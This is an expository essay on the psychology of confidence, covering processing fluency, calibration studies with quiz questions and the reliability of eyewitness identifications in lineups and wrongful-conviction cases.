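The mind handles both familiar scenes and sudden solutions easily. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency", and it has a well-documented effect on belief. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements that appeared every time came to seem truer, whether or not they were. This is the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process,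 which people mistake for a sign that it is true. Ease of reading can have a similar effect without repetition. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often.

Ease also seems to contribute to the feeling of insight. Wiley and Miller gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins, and asked for the first move they considered. The "Aha!" was strongest in people whose first move was already correct, although many psychologists had assumed that it comes from overcoming a mistaken approach. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an "Aha!" from cues such as a quick solution or the pleasure of finding one. These cues vary from puzzle to puzzle, and wrong answers to one matchstick problem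 had a higher average "Aha!" rating (2.76 out of 5) than right answers to another (2.52). *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022) found that hints people could not report having noticed made solutions feel more like insights, provided the hints were true.

Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that ease is the full explanation. Even among anagrams that people solved correctly, those with an "Aha!" led to higher truth ratings. And people who simply read the finished claims, which should have been easiest of all, rated them as less true than people who were given an anagram. A defender of the ease explanation could reply that the ease has to come as a surprise, as it does when a sentence suddenly makes sense after a struggle but not when someone reads a plain sentence. The existing experiments don't settle the matter, so it is safer to treat ease as one common ingredient of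 these feelings than as their only cause.

Relying on ease is often sensible. Suppose half the statements someone encounters are true, and that 60% of the true ones sound familiar but only 20% of the false ones do, because people repeat true statements more often. A familiar statement then has a 75% chance of being true. If an advertiser repeats false claims until 60% of those sound familiar too, the chance falls to 50%. Familiarity is then no longer evidence of truth, but a familiar statement feels the same as before.

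"Apple" comes to mind easily because it goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce", which also makes it the right answer. A place usually feels familiar because a person has been there, and someone who has been there can often say what is around the corner. Both kinds of experiment in this section produce the feeling without that connection to the right answer. Cleary's matching layouts create familiarity without any memory of the route, and Laukkonen's anagrams produce an "Aha!" that has nothing to do with free will. A coherent story can similarly make a prediction feel certain, whether or not the story is true.

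A person may be unable to tell where the feeling came from. The mathematician John Nash, who won a Nobel prize and suffered from delusions, believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He explained that he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

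## Confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions

Most laboratory research on overconfidence uses quiz questions, such as "Absinthe is (a) a precious stone; (b) a liqueur", an example from the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. People pick an answer and say how likely it is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Researchers can check the answer in an almanac, and people's confidence comes from ordinary memory rather than from a scene made to seem familiar or an anagram.

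In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are wrong when they feel certain. Some questions offered two answers, some offered only one ("Absinthe is a precious stone") and some left people to supply their own ("What is absinthe?"). People stated their confidence as a percentage or as odds. Answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, according to the summary of the results in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In typical experiments of the period, people were right on about 60% of the answers they gave a 70% chance of being right, and on about 75% of those they gave 90%.

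The participants in 1977 were also willing to bet money on the answers they were certain of, so they meant it when they said "100%". Someone who is certain of an answer should accept a bet that risks $10 to win $1. But if a fifth of such answers are wrong, a hundred of these bets win $80 and lose $200.

In this research, overconfidence usually means average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. Someone who averages 75% confidence and gets 65% right is overconfident by 10 points. This figure doesn't distinguish overprecision from overestimation, because too much confidence in each answer adds up to too high an expected score.

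### Hard tests and easy tests

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. A researcher who uses people's scores to decide which questions were hard will exaggerate the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) avoided this in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* by setting the difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and they counted a question as hard if the numbers were close.

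The participants were 12 untrained people, 15 who had practised with feedback on their calibration, and eight experts on overconfidence, including the researchers. Across the three groups, people got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

| Group | Right answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Rise in confidence per point of accuracy | Score at which confidence would match accuracy |
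|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.37 | 78% |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.60 | 58% |

The fourth column shows how much confidence rose from the hard questions to the easy ones, divided by how much accuracy rose. A figure of 1 would mean that both rose equally. Among untrained people, confidence rose only about a third as much as accuracy. The experts did better, but every one of them was underconfident overall, apparently because they had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence. When they marked an easy question 50%, they were right 59% of the time. Peirce and Jastrow had likewise underrated their own judgments of slight differences in weight.

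Underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones doesn't show that people misjudge their own knowledge. Imagine someone who is asked which of two populations is larger, can't tell whether they are close, and gives every answer a 75% chance of being right. If she gets 85% of the easy half right and 65% of the hard half, she is perfectly calibrated over the whole test but looks underconfident on the easy half and overconfident on the hard half. The same thing happened in the perception simulations, on trials with no signal. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves suggested a statistical explanation of this kind, adding that people have little information about a question's difficulty beyond how unsure they feel.

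### Reasons for and against

Untrained people were still overconfident on average. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look for reasons their answer is right and neglect reasons it might be wrong. They had 73 volunteers answer ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

Among the 68 volunteers whose answers were usable, listing reasons cut overconfidence from 9.1 points to 2.8. Confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4, though the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance. The average Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. The first score is poor. Without listing reasons, the volunteers were right 63% of the time, so they would have scored 0.233 by stating 63% confidence in every answer. Taken literally, their judgments about which answers deserved more confidence made their score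 worse.

The volunteers also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but hardly at all with the strength of reasons against it or for the alternative. This resembles the positive evidence bias in perception.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested whether reasons against an answer made the difference. After choosing an answer, some participants wrote one reason supporting it, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration modestly. Overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, which could have been chance, but the measure of miscalibration improved by more than chance would easily explain. Writing one reason of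 each kind produced no clear improvement. The theory does not easily explain this, since those participants had also considered a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues noticed that these opposing reasons often only qualified the supporting ones.

People may also overlook what they don't know. Someone comparing two cities might remember that one has a famous cathedral without noticing that they know nothing about the other. *Known Unknowns* (2015) found that people who thought more about such gaps while answering trivia questions were less overconfident. Asking people to list the gaps before judging their confidence reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative answer. Listing the gaps lowered confidence selectively, on topics where people had been overconfident.

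### Questions that mislead

Almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome, according to Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. Rome is warmer, and warmer cities are usually farther south, but Rome is an exception. Quiz writers prefer exceptions to obvious questions, such as whether Berlin is north of Rome. Someone whose rules of thumb work well in everyday life may therefore look overconfident on a quiz.

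Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed that people who don't know which of two cities is larger look for a clue that distinguishes them. For example, one German city might have a football team in the top division while the other doesn't. At the time of the study, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. According to the theory, people use the first clue that distinguishes the cities and report its usual success rate as their confidence. Someone who relied on football and said "91%" would then be well calibrated, provided that nobody had chosen the pairs to mislead people.

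To test this, the researchers randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Right when "100%" sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
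| 300 pairs from randomly drawn cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

On average, the students were overconfident by nearly 14 points on the ordinary quiz but were not overconfident on the city pairs. Even on the city pairs, they were wrong on 9% of the answers they called certain, and they underestimated their accuracy on answers they thought were little better than guesses.

The students also scored higher on the cities, so the hard–easy effect alone might explain the difference. The researchers picked out 50 city pairs that matched the quiz in difficulty and found the same overconfidence as on the quiz. This shows that the subject matter wasn't responsible. But it can't separate difficulty from trickiness, because the pairs that many students got wrong are likely to be the ones on which their clues failed.

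After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, their estimates were about one answer too low on average, although they had been overconfident about the individual answers. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people judge a single answer from what they know about cities, but judge a total from their experience of tests, which are often tricky. On the city pairs, which involved no trickery, the students underestimated their scores by about nine. Another explanation is that they guessed "about half" each time. Their estimates averaged roughly 25 out of 50 on the quiz and 27 on the cities, while their real scores averaged about 26 and 36.

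At the end, the students also estimated what share of the answers at each confidence level had been right. These figures combine the quiz with the city pairs.

| Confidence when answering | Estimated share right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 89% |
| 91–99% | 83% | 82% |
| 81–90% | 73% | 75% |
| 71–80% | 64% | 70% |
| 61–70% | 57% | 66% |
| 51–60% | 54% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |

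Misunderstanding what the percentages meant is unlikely to explain much of the students' overconfidence. Some may have used the numbers to express a feeling rather than to predict how often they would be right, so the researchers told 97 new students, in writing and aloud, that the percentage they gave a set of answers should match the percentage of those answers that were right. These students were still overconfident by 14 to 16 points on the quiz, compared with 2 to 4 points on a new random sample of cities.

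Warning half of the first group about overconfidence had no effect either. A prize for the best performance (20 marks or a bottle of French champagne) slightly increased the confidence of students who hadn't been warned, but didn't make them more accurate.

### Random error can look like overconfidence

In an experiment described in *From a Measure of Confidence* (Defays, 2025), people rated their confidence in the same answers twice on a six-level scale and changed their rating more than half the time. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that such inconsistency can make an unbiased person look biased.

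Suppose someone answers 300 questions and feels 60% confident on 100 of them, 80% on another 100 and 100% on the rest. The confidence she feels is perfectly calibrated, but she sometimes writes down a neighbouring figure by mistake.

| Inner confidence | Writes 60% | Writes 80% | Writes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 answers | 20 answers | 0 answers |
| 80% | 20 answers | 60 answers | 20 answers |
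| 100% | 0 answers | 20 answers | 80 answers |

Suppose someone writes "100%" beside a hundred answers. Eighty of them are certain to be right, but she was really only 80% sure of the other 20, and 16 of those are right. Her "100%" answers are therefore right 96% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. If she was also really 80% sure of a fifth of her "60%" answers, and 60% sure of the rest, her "60%" answers are right 64% of the time, which looks like underconfidence.

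The pattern reverses if a researcher starts from the respondent's inner confidence. On the hundred questions where she was bound to be right, the figures she wrote average 96%, so she looks underconfident about the things she knows best. Psychologists had reported both patterns in separate lines of research. People seemed too cautious in studies that averaged their estimates of probabilities the researchers knew, and too bold in studies that grouped answers by stated confidence and checked their accuracy. Random error can produce both results from the same set of answers.

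Error also creates a hard–easy effect at the ends of the scale. Someone who knows nothing about a topic should write "50%" every time, and because the scale starts there, any error must be upwards. If she writes "60%" a quarter of the time, her average confidence is 52.5%, but only half her answers are right. Someone who knows every answer should always write "100%", so any error must be downwards and makes her look underconfident.

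Luck adds to the problem. Two people might both know enough to get 75% of the questions right, and both say they are 75% sure. If one scores 80% on a short test and the other 70%, the first will look underconfident by 5 points and the second overconfident by 5, although both judged their knowledge correctly.

In the example with 300 questions, the slips up and down balance, so there is no overconfidence on average. Slips at the end of the scale can also account for errors among "certain" answers, but only if they are large. For those answers to be wrong a fifth of the time, as in 1977, a person with perfectly calibrated inner confidence would have to feel only 80% sure, on average, when writing "100%".

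### How much overconfidence is left

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results for 130 sets of two-choice questions. For 35 of the sets, researchers had chosen the questions at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. For the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or hadn't said how. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of set. People got 72% of the questions right in the random sets and 64% in the others, so they were overconfident by 1 percentage point on the random sets and 9 points on the rest.

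Difficulty explains only part of this gap. Among question sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence averaged 5 points for random sets and 10 points for the others.

To see how much of the hard–easy effect remained, Juslin and his colleagues drew a line through the results and used it to estimate overconfidence at two scores. They then corrected 17 random sets from their own laboratory. To remove the effect of luck, they used half the data to measure how hard a set was and the other half to measure overconfidence, a method they borrowed from Klayman, Soll and others.

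| Question sets | Overconfidence at 50% right | Overconfidence at 100% right |
|---|---|---|
| Not random | +20 points | −17 points |
| Random | +12 points | −14 points |
| Random, corrected for the ends of the scale | +8 points | −12 points |
| Random, corrected for luck as well | +3 points | −6 points |

The correction for the ends of the scale assumes a typical slip of about 14 percentage points. Juslin and his colleagues chose that figure because it made their model closely fit almost 40,000 answers. They warn that errors in the corrections may add up. The fully corrected line is so uncertain that its true slope could be zero or about twice the estimate.

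Critics had objected that random questions were too easy to reveal overconfidence. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found overconfidence on hard questions about American states, including which of two states had the higher level of education, a topic on which people did no better than guessing. Juslin and his colleagues replied that error alone would produce some overconfidence on a test that hard. They argued that a general bias should also appear on tests where people got more than 75% right, and they found no significant overconfidence on any random set of questions that easy. They also asked why people who habitually look for supporting reasons would switch to looking for contrary ones whenever the questions were easy.

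This is a good argument against a large bias that affects everyone equally on every question. It is weaker against the experiments on listing reasons. On an easy test, slips in the other direction could hide a small bias, and the argument doesn't explain why listing contrary reasons can improve calibration. It also doesn't help people who have to rely on someone else's answers. Someone who knows nothing about the education levels of American states but sounds fairly sure will mislead them, whether the cause is a biased search of memory or a slip in writing down a confidence level.

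The dispute settled that a quiz can't measure how overconfident people are in general, because the result depends heavily on who chose the questions and how. It also showed that much of the hard–easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. It left open which mental process produces the remaining overconfidence, and whether people store the success rates of their clues as accurately as Gigerenzer's theory assumes. Juslin and his colleagues said that their results did not prove that assumption.

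Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also found little overconfidence on two-choice questions once they had allowed for the statistical effects. The remaining overconfidence varied between topics and between people, but not systematically with difficulty. The differences between people were fairly stable. In 2023 Lawson, Larrick and Soll reported strong evidence that some people are consistently more overconfident than others. Defays analysed students' answers to 60 two-choice questions and found a general tendency to overestimate, but very different patterns of error from one student to another.

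### Why ranges are too narrow

Klayman and his colleagues found much more overconfidence when they asked people for a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Such ranges typically contain it only about half the time. The earlier review by Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same problem when people were supposed to be 98% sure. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside their ranges, instead of 2%.

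People who are nearly calibrated when they judge how likely a statement is to be true can be badly overconfident when they give a range for a quantity. For example, they might be asked how likely it is that the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million, or asked to give a range for the population. The size of the difference is surprising because both questions can draw on the same knowledge.

Random error in the width of people's 90% ranges is part of the reason those ranges contain the true figure less than 90% of the time. Suppose the errors in a person's estimates follow a bell curve, and her 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow. The wide ranges contain the true figure 99% of the time and the narrow ones only 59%, for an average of 79%. The average falls below 90% because widening a range that already contains the true figure 90%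 of the time can add at most 10 percentage points, while narrowing it can subtract many more.

But two of the same researchers later concluded that the main cause is that people's ranges are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow would contain the true figure 49% of the time, about as often as people's ranges really do. In 1999, Juslin's group instead attributed most of the gap between formats to random error and a smaller part to anchoring, which here means starting from a best guess and not moving far enough from it.

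In 2007 Juslin, Winman and Patrik Hansson suggested another reason, that people can recall only a few comparable cases and treat them as if they covered the full range. Someone asked for the population of an unfamiliar town might think of four similar towns and give the range from the smallest population to the largest. If those four are a random sample, the range will contain the new town's population only 60% of the time on average. The person has reported quite accurately what she remembers, but hasn't allowed for the towns she didn't think of.

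This mistake is less obvious in two-choice questions. If three of the four towns have more than 20,000 inhabitants, "75%" is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the new one does too. Such estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors roughly cancel over many questions. Errors in estimating the size of the largest town don't cancel in this way, because the largest town in a small sample is nearly always smaller than the largest overall.

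### Sure of what everyone thinks

Asher Koriat, who had run the experiments on listing reasons, later proposed that confidence reflects how consistently an answer comes to mind. As Defays explains this theory, a person thinks of a few considerations when asked a question and chooses the answer that most of them favour. The more the considerations agree, the surer the person feels. Confidence is then an estimate of whether the person would reach the same answer by searching their memory again, not whether the answer is right.

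People who live in the same society have much the same associations, so the theory implies that they should feel surer of popular answers than of unusual ones. Suppose 80% of the considerations that a question might bring to mind favour answer A, and each person thinks of five at random. About 94% of people will then choose A, and on average 83% of the considerations they thought of will support it. The other 6% will choose B because they happened to think of an unusual selection. On average, only 62% of their considerations will support B, so they should feel less sure.

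This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is true. If A is true, people who feel surer are more often right, but if A is false, as with the claim that New York is north of Rome, they are more often wrong. Koriat reported this reversal in 2008. People with the right answer were more confident than those with the wrong one on questions that most people got right, but less confident on questions that most people got wrong. Similarly, when one person answers the same question several times, they are more confident when they give their most frequent answer.

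In 2012 Koriat showed how confidence could mislead a group. He paired up people who had answered separately and, for each question, took the more confident person's answer. The answers chosen this way were more accurate than the better member's on questions most people got right, but less accurate than either member's on questions most people got wrong.

Koriat's theory also gives another explanation of the Konstanz results. Associations that most people share are usually sound, or they would be of little use, so on a random sample of questions people tend to be more accurate when they are more confident. A quiz writer who looks for surprising facts selects questions to which the popular answer is wrong. Both explanations imply that confidence will mislead people on such questions, but Koriat's doesn't require people to have learned how often each clue gives the right answer.

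Agreement may not be the whole explanation. Defays describes a study by Jonathan Tullis and Robert Goldstone in which students who already agreed on an answer discussed it with one another. Their confidence rose more if the answer was right than if it was wrong. A right answer may be easier to support with good reasons when someone has to explain it aloud.

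## The certainty of eyewitnesses

An eyewitness who picks a face out of a police lineup is remembering rather than predicting, but a juror who hears a confident witness has the same problem as anyone who hears a confident forecast. A generation ago, researchers mostly believed that an eyewitness's confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 scientists for *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* and found that opinion had changed. According to Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, 90% agreed that confidence can be informative if the police run the lineup properly and immediately ask the witness how sure they are.

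The case of Jennifer Thompson shows why it matters when a witness's confidence is measured. In 1985 she confidently told a jury that Ronald Cotton had raped her. The jury convicted him largely on her word, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, recount that when she first looked at a photo lineup, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and she became increasingly confident.

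In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield reproduced this effect in an experiment. People watched a video of a gunman and then tried to pick him out of a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who chose was wrong. The experimenters told some of them that they had identified the suspect. These people later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view, than people who were told nothing. As with hindsight bias, new information changed their memory of their earlier thinking.

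Witnesses can also reassure each other. Genetic Literacy Project's *6 eyewitnesses identified a Texas man as a murderer* (2021) describes how six people wrongly identified a man named Grant. Three remembered a detective telling them that others had picked the same man, though the detective denied it. A couple remembered confirming each other's choice. One witness reported identifying Grant without any doubt or hesitation, but after such feedback, even an honest witness might forget hesitating.

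### Why courts stopped trusting confidence

By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of them. Jurors find a witness's certainty persuasive. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* describes a study of mock jurors by the psychologists Cutler, Penrod and Stuve. Of ten factors known to affect the accuracy of identifications, only the witness's confidence consistently influenced the jurors.

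Psychologists repeatedly reported weak correlations between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy. In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a court that average estimates ranged from little more than 0 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Courts had already begun to respond. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey later adopted an instruction that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

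However, confident witnesses can be right most of the time even when the correlation between confidence and accuracy is low. Suppose 100 witnesses identify a suspect. Eighty of them say they are 95% sure, and 76 of those are right. The other 20 say they are 75% sure, and 15 are right. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, so a juror can expect those who say they are 95% sure to be right 95% of the time. But the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy is only 0.28, because nearly all of them are confident and nearly all are right, so neither measure varies much.

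Researchers also disagreed about what to count as an error. A typical lineup contains one suspect and at least five "fillers", people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler is wrong, but the filler won't be prosecuted. Courts need to know how often witnesses who pick the *suspect* are right, and counting filler picks as errors can make confident witnesses look much less reliable than they are when they pick the suspect.

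### What a lineup needs

Wixted and Wells argued that the courts had drawn too broad a conclusion. Confidence at trial is a poor guide, but they found that confidence at the first identification is a good one if the police follow certain rules:

- The lineup contains only one suspect. Police once showed some witnesses lineups made up entirely of suspects, so that any choice could lead to a charge.
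- The fillers match the description of the culprit well enough that the suspect does not stand out.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect, and so cannot give hints.
- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone can comment on the choice.

In the reviewed studies that met these conditions, witnesses who identified a suspect with high confidence were usually right at least 95% of the time. An unfair lineup can make even a very confident choice unreliable. A hesitant choice is a warning sign no matter how the police ran the lineup.

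The police should also test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. In UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice*, the psychologist John Wixted explains that an innocent suspect's face enters the witness's memory during the first lineup, so it will look familiar at a second lineup or in court, and the witness may not realise why. Researchers who disagree with Wixted on other matters accept this. Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett joined him in writing a paper that recommends a single test, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *One and Done*. Yet the American rules of evidence favour testimony given at trial, under oath and open to cross-examination, according to *The science of human memory versus the federal rules of evidence* (2026).

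### Real robberies and staged crimes

Researchers know who committed a crime staged in the laboratory, but they usually don't know who committed a real one, so they cannot simply count how often confident witnesses in real cases are right. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compares evidence from the two settings.

The real cases were 348 lineups that the Houston police ran in robbery investigations. Most robbers were armed, and most identifications were of someone of a different race from the witness, which tends to make faces harder to recognise. The officers did not know who the suspect was, and witnesses immediately described their choice as "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive".

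Wixted and Mickes used a model based on signal detection theory to estimate how many of the identified suspects were guilty. In the model, each face matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the witness picks the best match if it is good enough. An innocent suspect in a fair lineup is another face that happens to fit the description, so witnesses should pick an innocent suspect no more often than they pick any one filler.

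Filler picks give a rough estimate of how many innocent suspects witnesses chose. In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, witnesses would be expected to choose the innocent suspect once for every five times they choose a filler. Houston witnesses picked fillers with high confidence 17 times. Even if all 17 picks came from lineups with an innocent suspect, witnesses would be expected to have picked only about three or four innocent suspects with the same confidence.

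| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Innocent suspects expected, at most | Suspects guilty, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 28% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 76% |
| High | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 95% |

The staged crime came from an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells with 6,230 participants. They saw the culprit at one of five simulated distances, from 10 to 210 feet, and rated their confidence out of 100 after viewing a lineup. The next table shows the choices participants made when they saw all six photographs at once. About half of these lineups contained the culprit. The others had no designated suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted one in six choices from them as choices of an innocent suspect and the rest as choices of fillers.

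| Confidence | Guilty suspect | Innocent suspect | Filler | Right, among suspects picked | Right, among all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 65 | 474 | 80% | 33% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 20 | 143 | 92% | 57% |
| High (90–100) | 414 | 9 | 60 | 98% | 86% |

The last two columns show how much the measured accuracy depends on whether choosing a filler counts as an error. When Wixted and Mickes included the participants who saw the photographs one at a time, and adjusted the figures so that exactly half the lineups contained the culprit, highly confident witnesses who picked a suspect were right about 97% of the time. The model gave about the same figure for Houston on the same assumption.

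### How many suspects are guilty

But in Houston, probably fewer than half the suspects were guilty. The model's best estimate was 35%, and Wixted and Mickes know of no other such estimate for any police force. A lower base rate makes an identification less trustworthy. If half of all suspects are guilty and confident witnesses are right 97% of the time, they pick about 32 guilty suspects for every innocent one. If only 35% are guilty, the ratio falls to 32 × 35/65, or about 17 to 1, and confident witnesses are right about 95% of the time.

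Confident identifications could be much less accurate where the police put people in lineups on little more than a hunch. If only one suspect in ten were guilty, they would be right 78% of the time. A modest drop in the base rate, the share of suspects who are guilty, reduces the accuracy of low-confidence identifications more than that of confident ones. In the online experiment, low-confidence identifications were right 80% of the time when half the suspects were guilty, but they would be right only 68% of the time if 35% of suspects were guilty.

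Researchers can use the method to estimate how many suspects are guilty without knowing whether any particular suspect is. Wixted and Mickes tested it by combining the lineups from the online experiment as though they did not know which ones contained the culprit. The model estimated that 45% of the suspects in one set were guilty, when the true figure was 50%, and 60% in another, when it was 61%. When they mixed the lineups so that 35% contained the culprit, the estimates were 32% and 37%. This is good evidence that the method works with fair lineups and thousands of witnesses, but an estimate from 348 real cases is bound to be less precise.

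### What the exonerations show

Wixted has also argued that the wrongful convictions support trusting a witness's first response. If witnesses like Thompson hesitated at the first lineup, their hesitation was a useful warning that the courts later ignored. He and his co-authors expressed this view in the title of a 2018 article, *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory Was Not the Problem*.

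Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, replied that nobody knows how confident most of these witnesses were at first. Garrett had collected the original data from 161 trials of people whom DNA later cleared. In 64 trials, the witness had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 15, they said they had never seen the culprit's face. Some trials had more than one of these problems, so the total is 91 trials. The records of the other 70 mention none of these problems, but they don't show whether the first identification was hesitant or confident. Only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure.

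Even the known cases mostly depend on what witnesses said at trial about their earlier confidence, a kind of memory that feedback distorts. Lawyers may also have asked only about the most obvious problems, such as a witness who first picked someone else. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore object to the claim by Wixted and colleagues that "in no such case was a witness both mistaken and highly confident".

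A larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025 did find such witnesses. Science Focus reports that his team examined more than 900 exonerations and found accounts of the first identification in 208. In 18 of these, the witness had been confident and wrong. The other 190 witnesses had hesitated, picked a filler or said that the culprit wasn't in the lineup. This supports Wixted's view that confident mistakes at the first test are uncommon among known wrongful convictions. However, the accounts are missing for more than three quarters of the cases, and the available ones may not be typical, since a weak first identification can help a prisoner get a conviction overturned. Wixted has counted five exonerations in which this happened.

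The 18 cases also cannot show how often confident witnesses are wrong. That would require knowing how many confident witnesses were right, and Berkowitz and colleagues point out that no database records how many arrests or trials depend on eyewitnesses, or how confident those witnesses were.

### Contamination before the first lineup

Even a properly run lineup can test a memory that something else has already changed. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. Convinced that the man is his attacker, the clerk takes the newspaper to the police. They put the man in a lineup, and the clerk picks him with high confidence. Although this is the first official test of the clerk's memory, he may be recognising the man from the photograph.

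An analysis of real cases suggests that witnesses often influence an investigation before the lineup. By July 2019, the National Registry of Exonerations listed 703 people whose wrongful convictions rested partly on mistaken identification. In 321 of these cases, or 46%, the police first suspected the person because of a witness's memory. Some witnesses gave a description that fitted the wrong person, while others saw someone in the street and told the police it was their attacker.

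This matters for the Houston estimate, which assumes that witnesses are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than to pick any given filler. If they were instead as likely to pick an innocent suspect as all five fillers combined, up to 17 of the 71 suspects they confidently identified could have been innocent. The minimum accuracy in the table would then fall from 95% to 76%.

Wixted and Mickes tested whether the lineups were biased against innocent suspects. In earlier work on the Houston lineups, 48 people who had only the witnesses' descriptions picked out the suspects no better than chance. This suggests that the fillers were not badly chosen, but it could not show whether a witness had already seen the suspect's photograph elsewhere. Wixted and Mickes therefore changed the model to allow innocent suspects to match witnesses' memories better than fillers did. The new model did not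 fit the data any better than the old one, and assuming even a small bias made the fit worse. The method had detected bias in 200,000 simulated decisions, but with only 348 real ones, it could more easily miss a small bias.

The two sides now agree on more than they once did. In *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025), Wixted, Mickes and several other researchers agreed that the link between confidence and accuracy depends on how the police found the suspect, how they designed and ran the lineup, and when they asked about confidence. The group included Ryan Fitzgerald, who had suggested that the Houston lineups might be biased. Loftus, who co-wrote the reply by Berkowitz and colleagues, still thinks that Wixted overstates how accurate memory is.

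### Poor views and poor witnesses

High confidence may also be less reliable when the witness had a poor view. In the online experiment, most people who had seen the culprit from far away realised that their memory was weak. A third of the 10-foot group identified a suspect with high confidence, compared with fewer than 3% of the 210-foot group. The 33 high-confidence identifications at 210 feet were still about 89% accurate. These witnesses adjusted their confidence for difficulty more than people did when Xue and colleagues had them judge tilted patterns. Wixted and Mickes think that witnesses who know they had a poor view wait for a stronger match before they say they are sure.

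In another experiment, by Lockamyeir and colleagues, that adjustment was not enough. People who had seen the culprit from 20 metres could hardly tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Only 19 of the 1,194 people in that group confidently identified a suspect, and 63% of those 19 were right. Wixted and Mickes reply that a few careless participants could have distorted the result in such a small sample. That is possible, but which explanation is right still matters to a jury judging a confident witness who stood 20 metres away.

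Some people are also worse at judging their own memory for faces. Berkowitz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Grabman and colleagues in which people with weak face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. A court usually doesn't know whether a witness is one of these people. In the same study, quick decisions also helped predict accuracy, so a witness who is certain within a few seconds deserves more trust than one who becomes certain after a long look.

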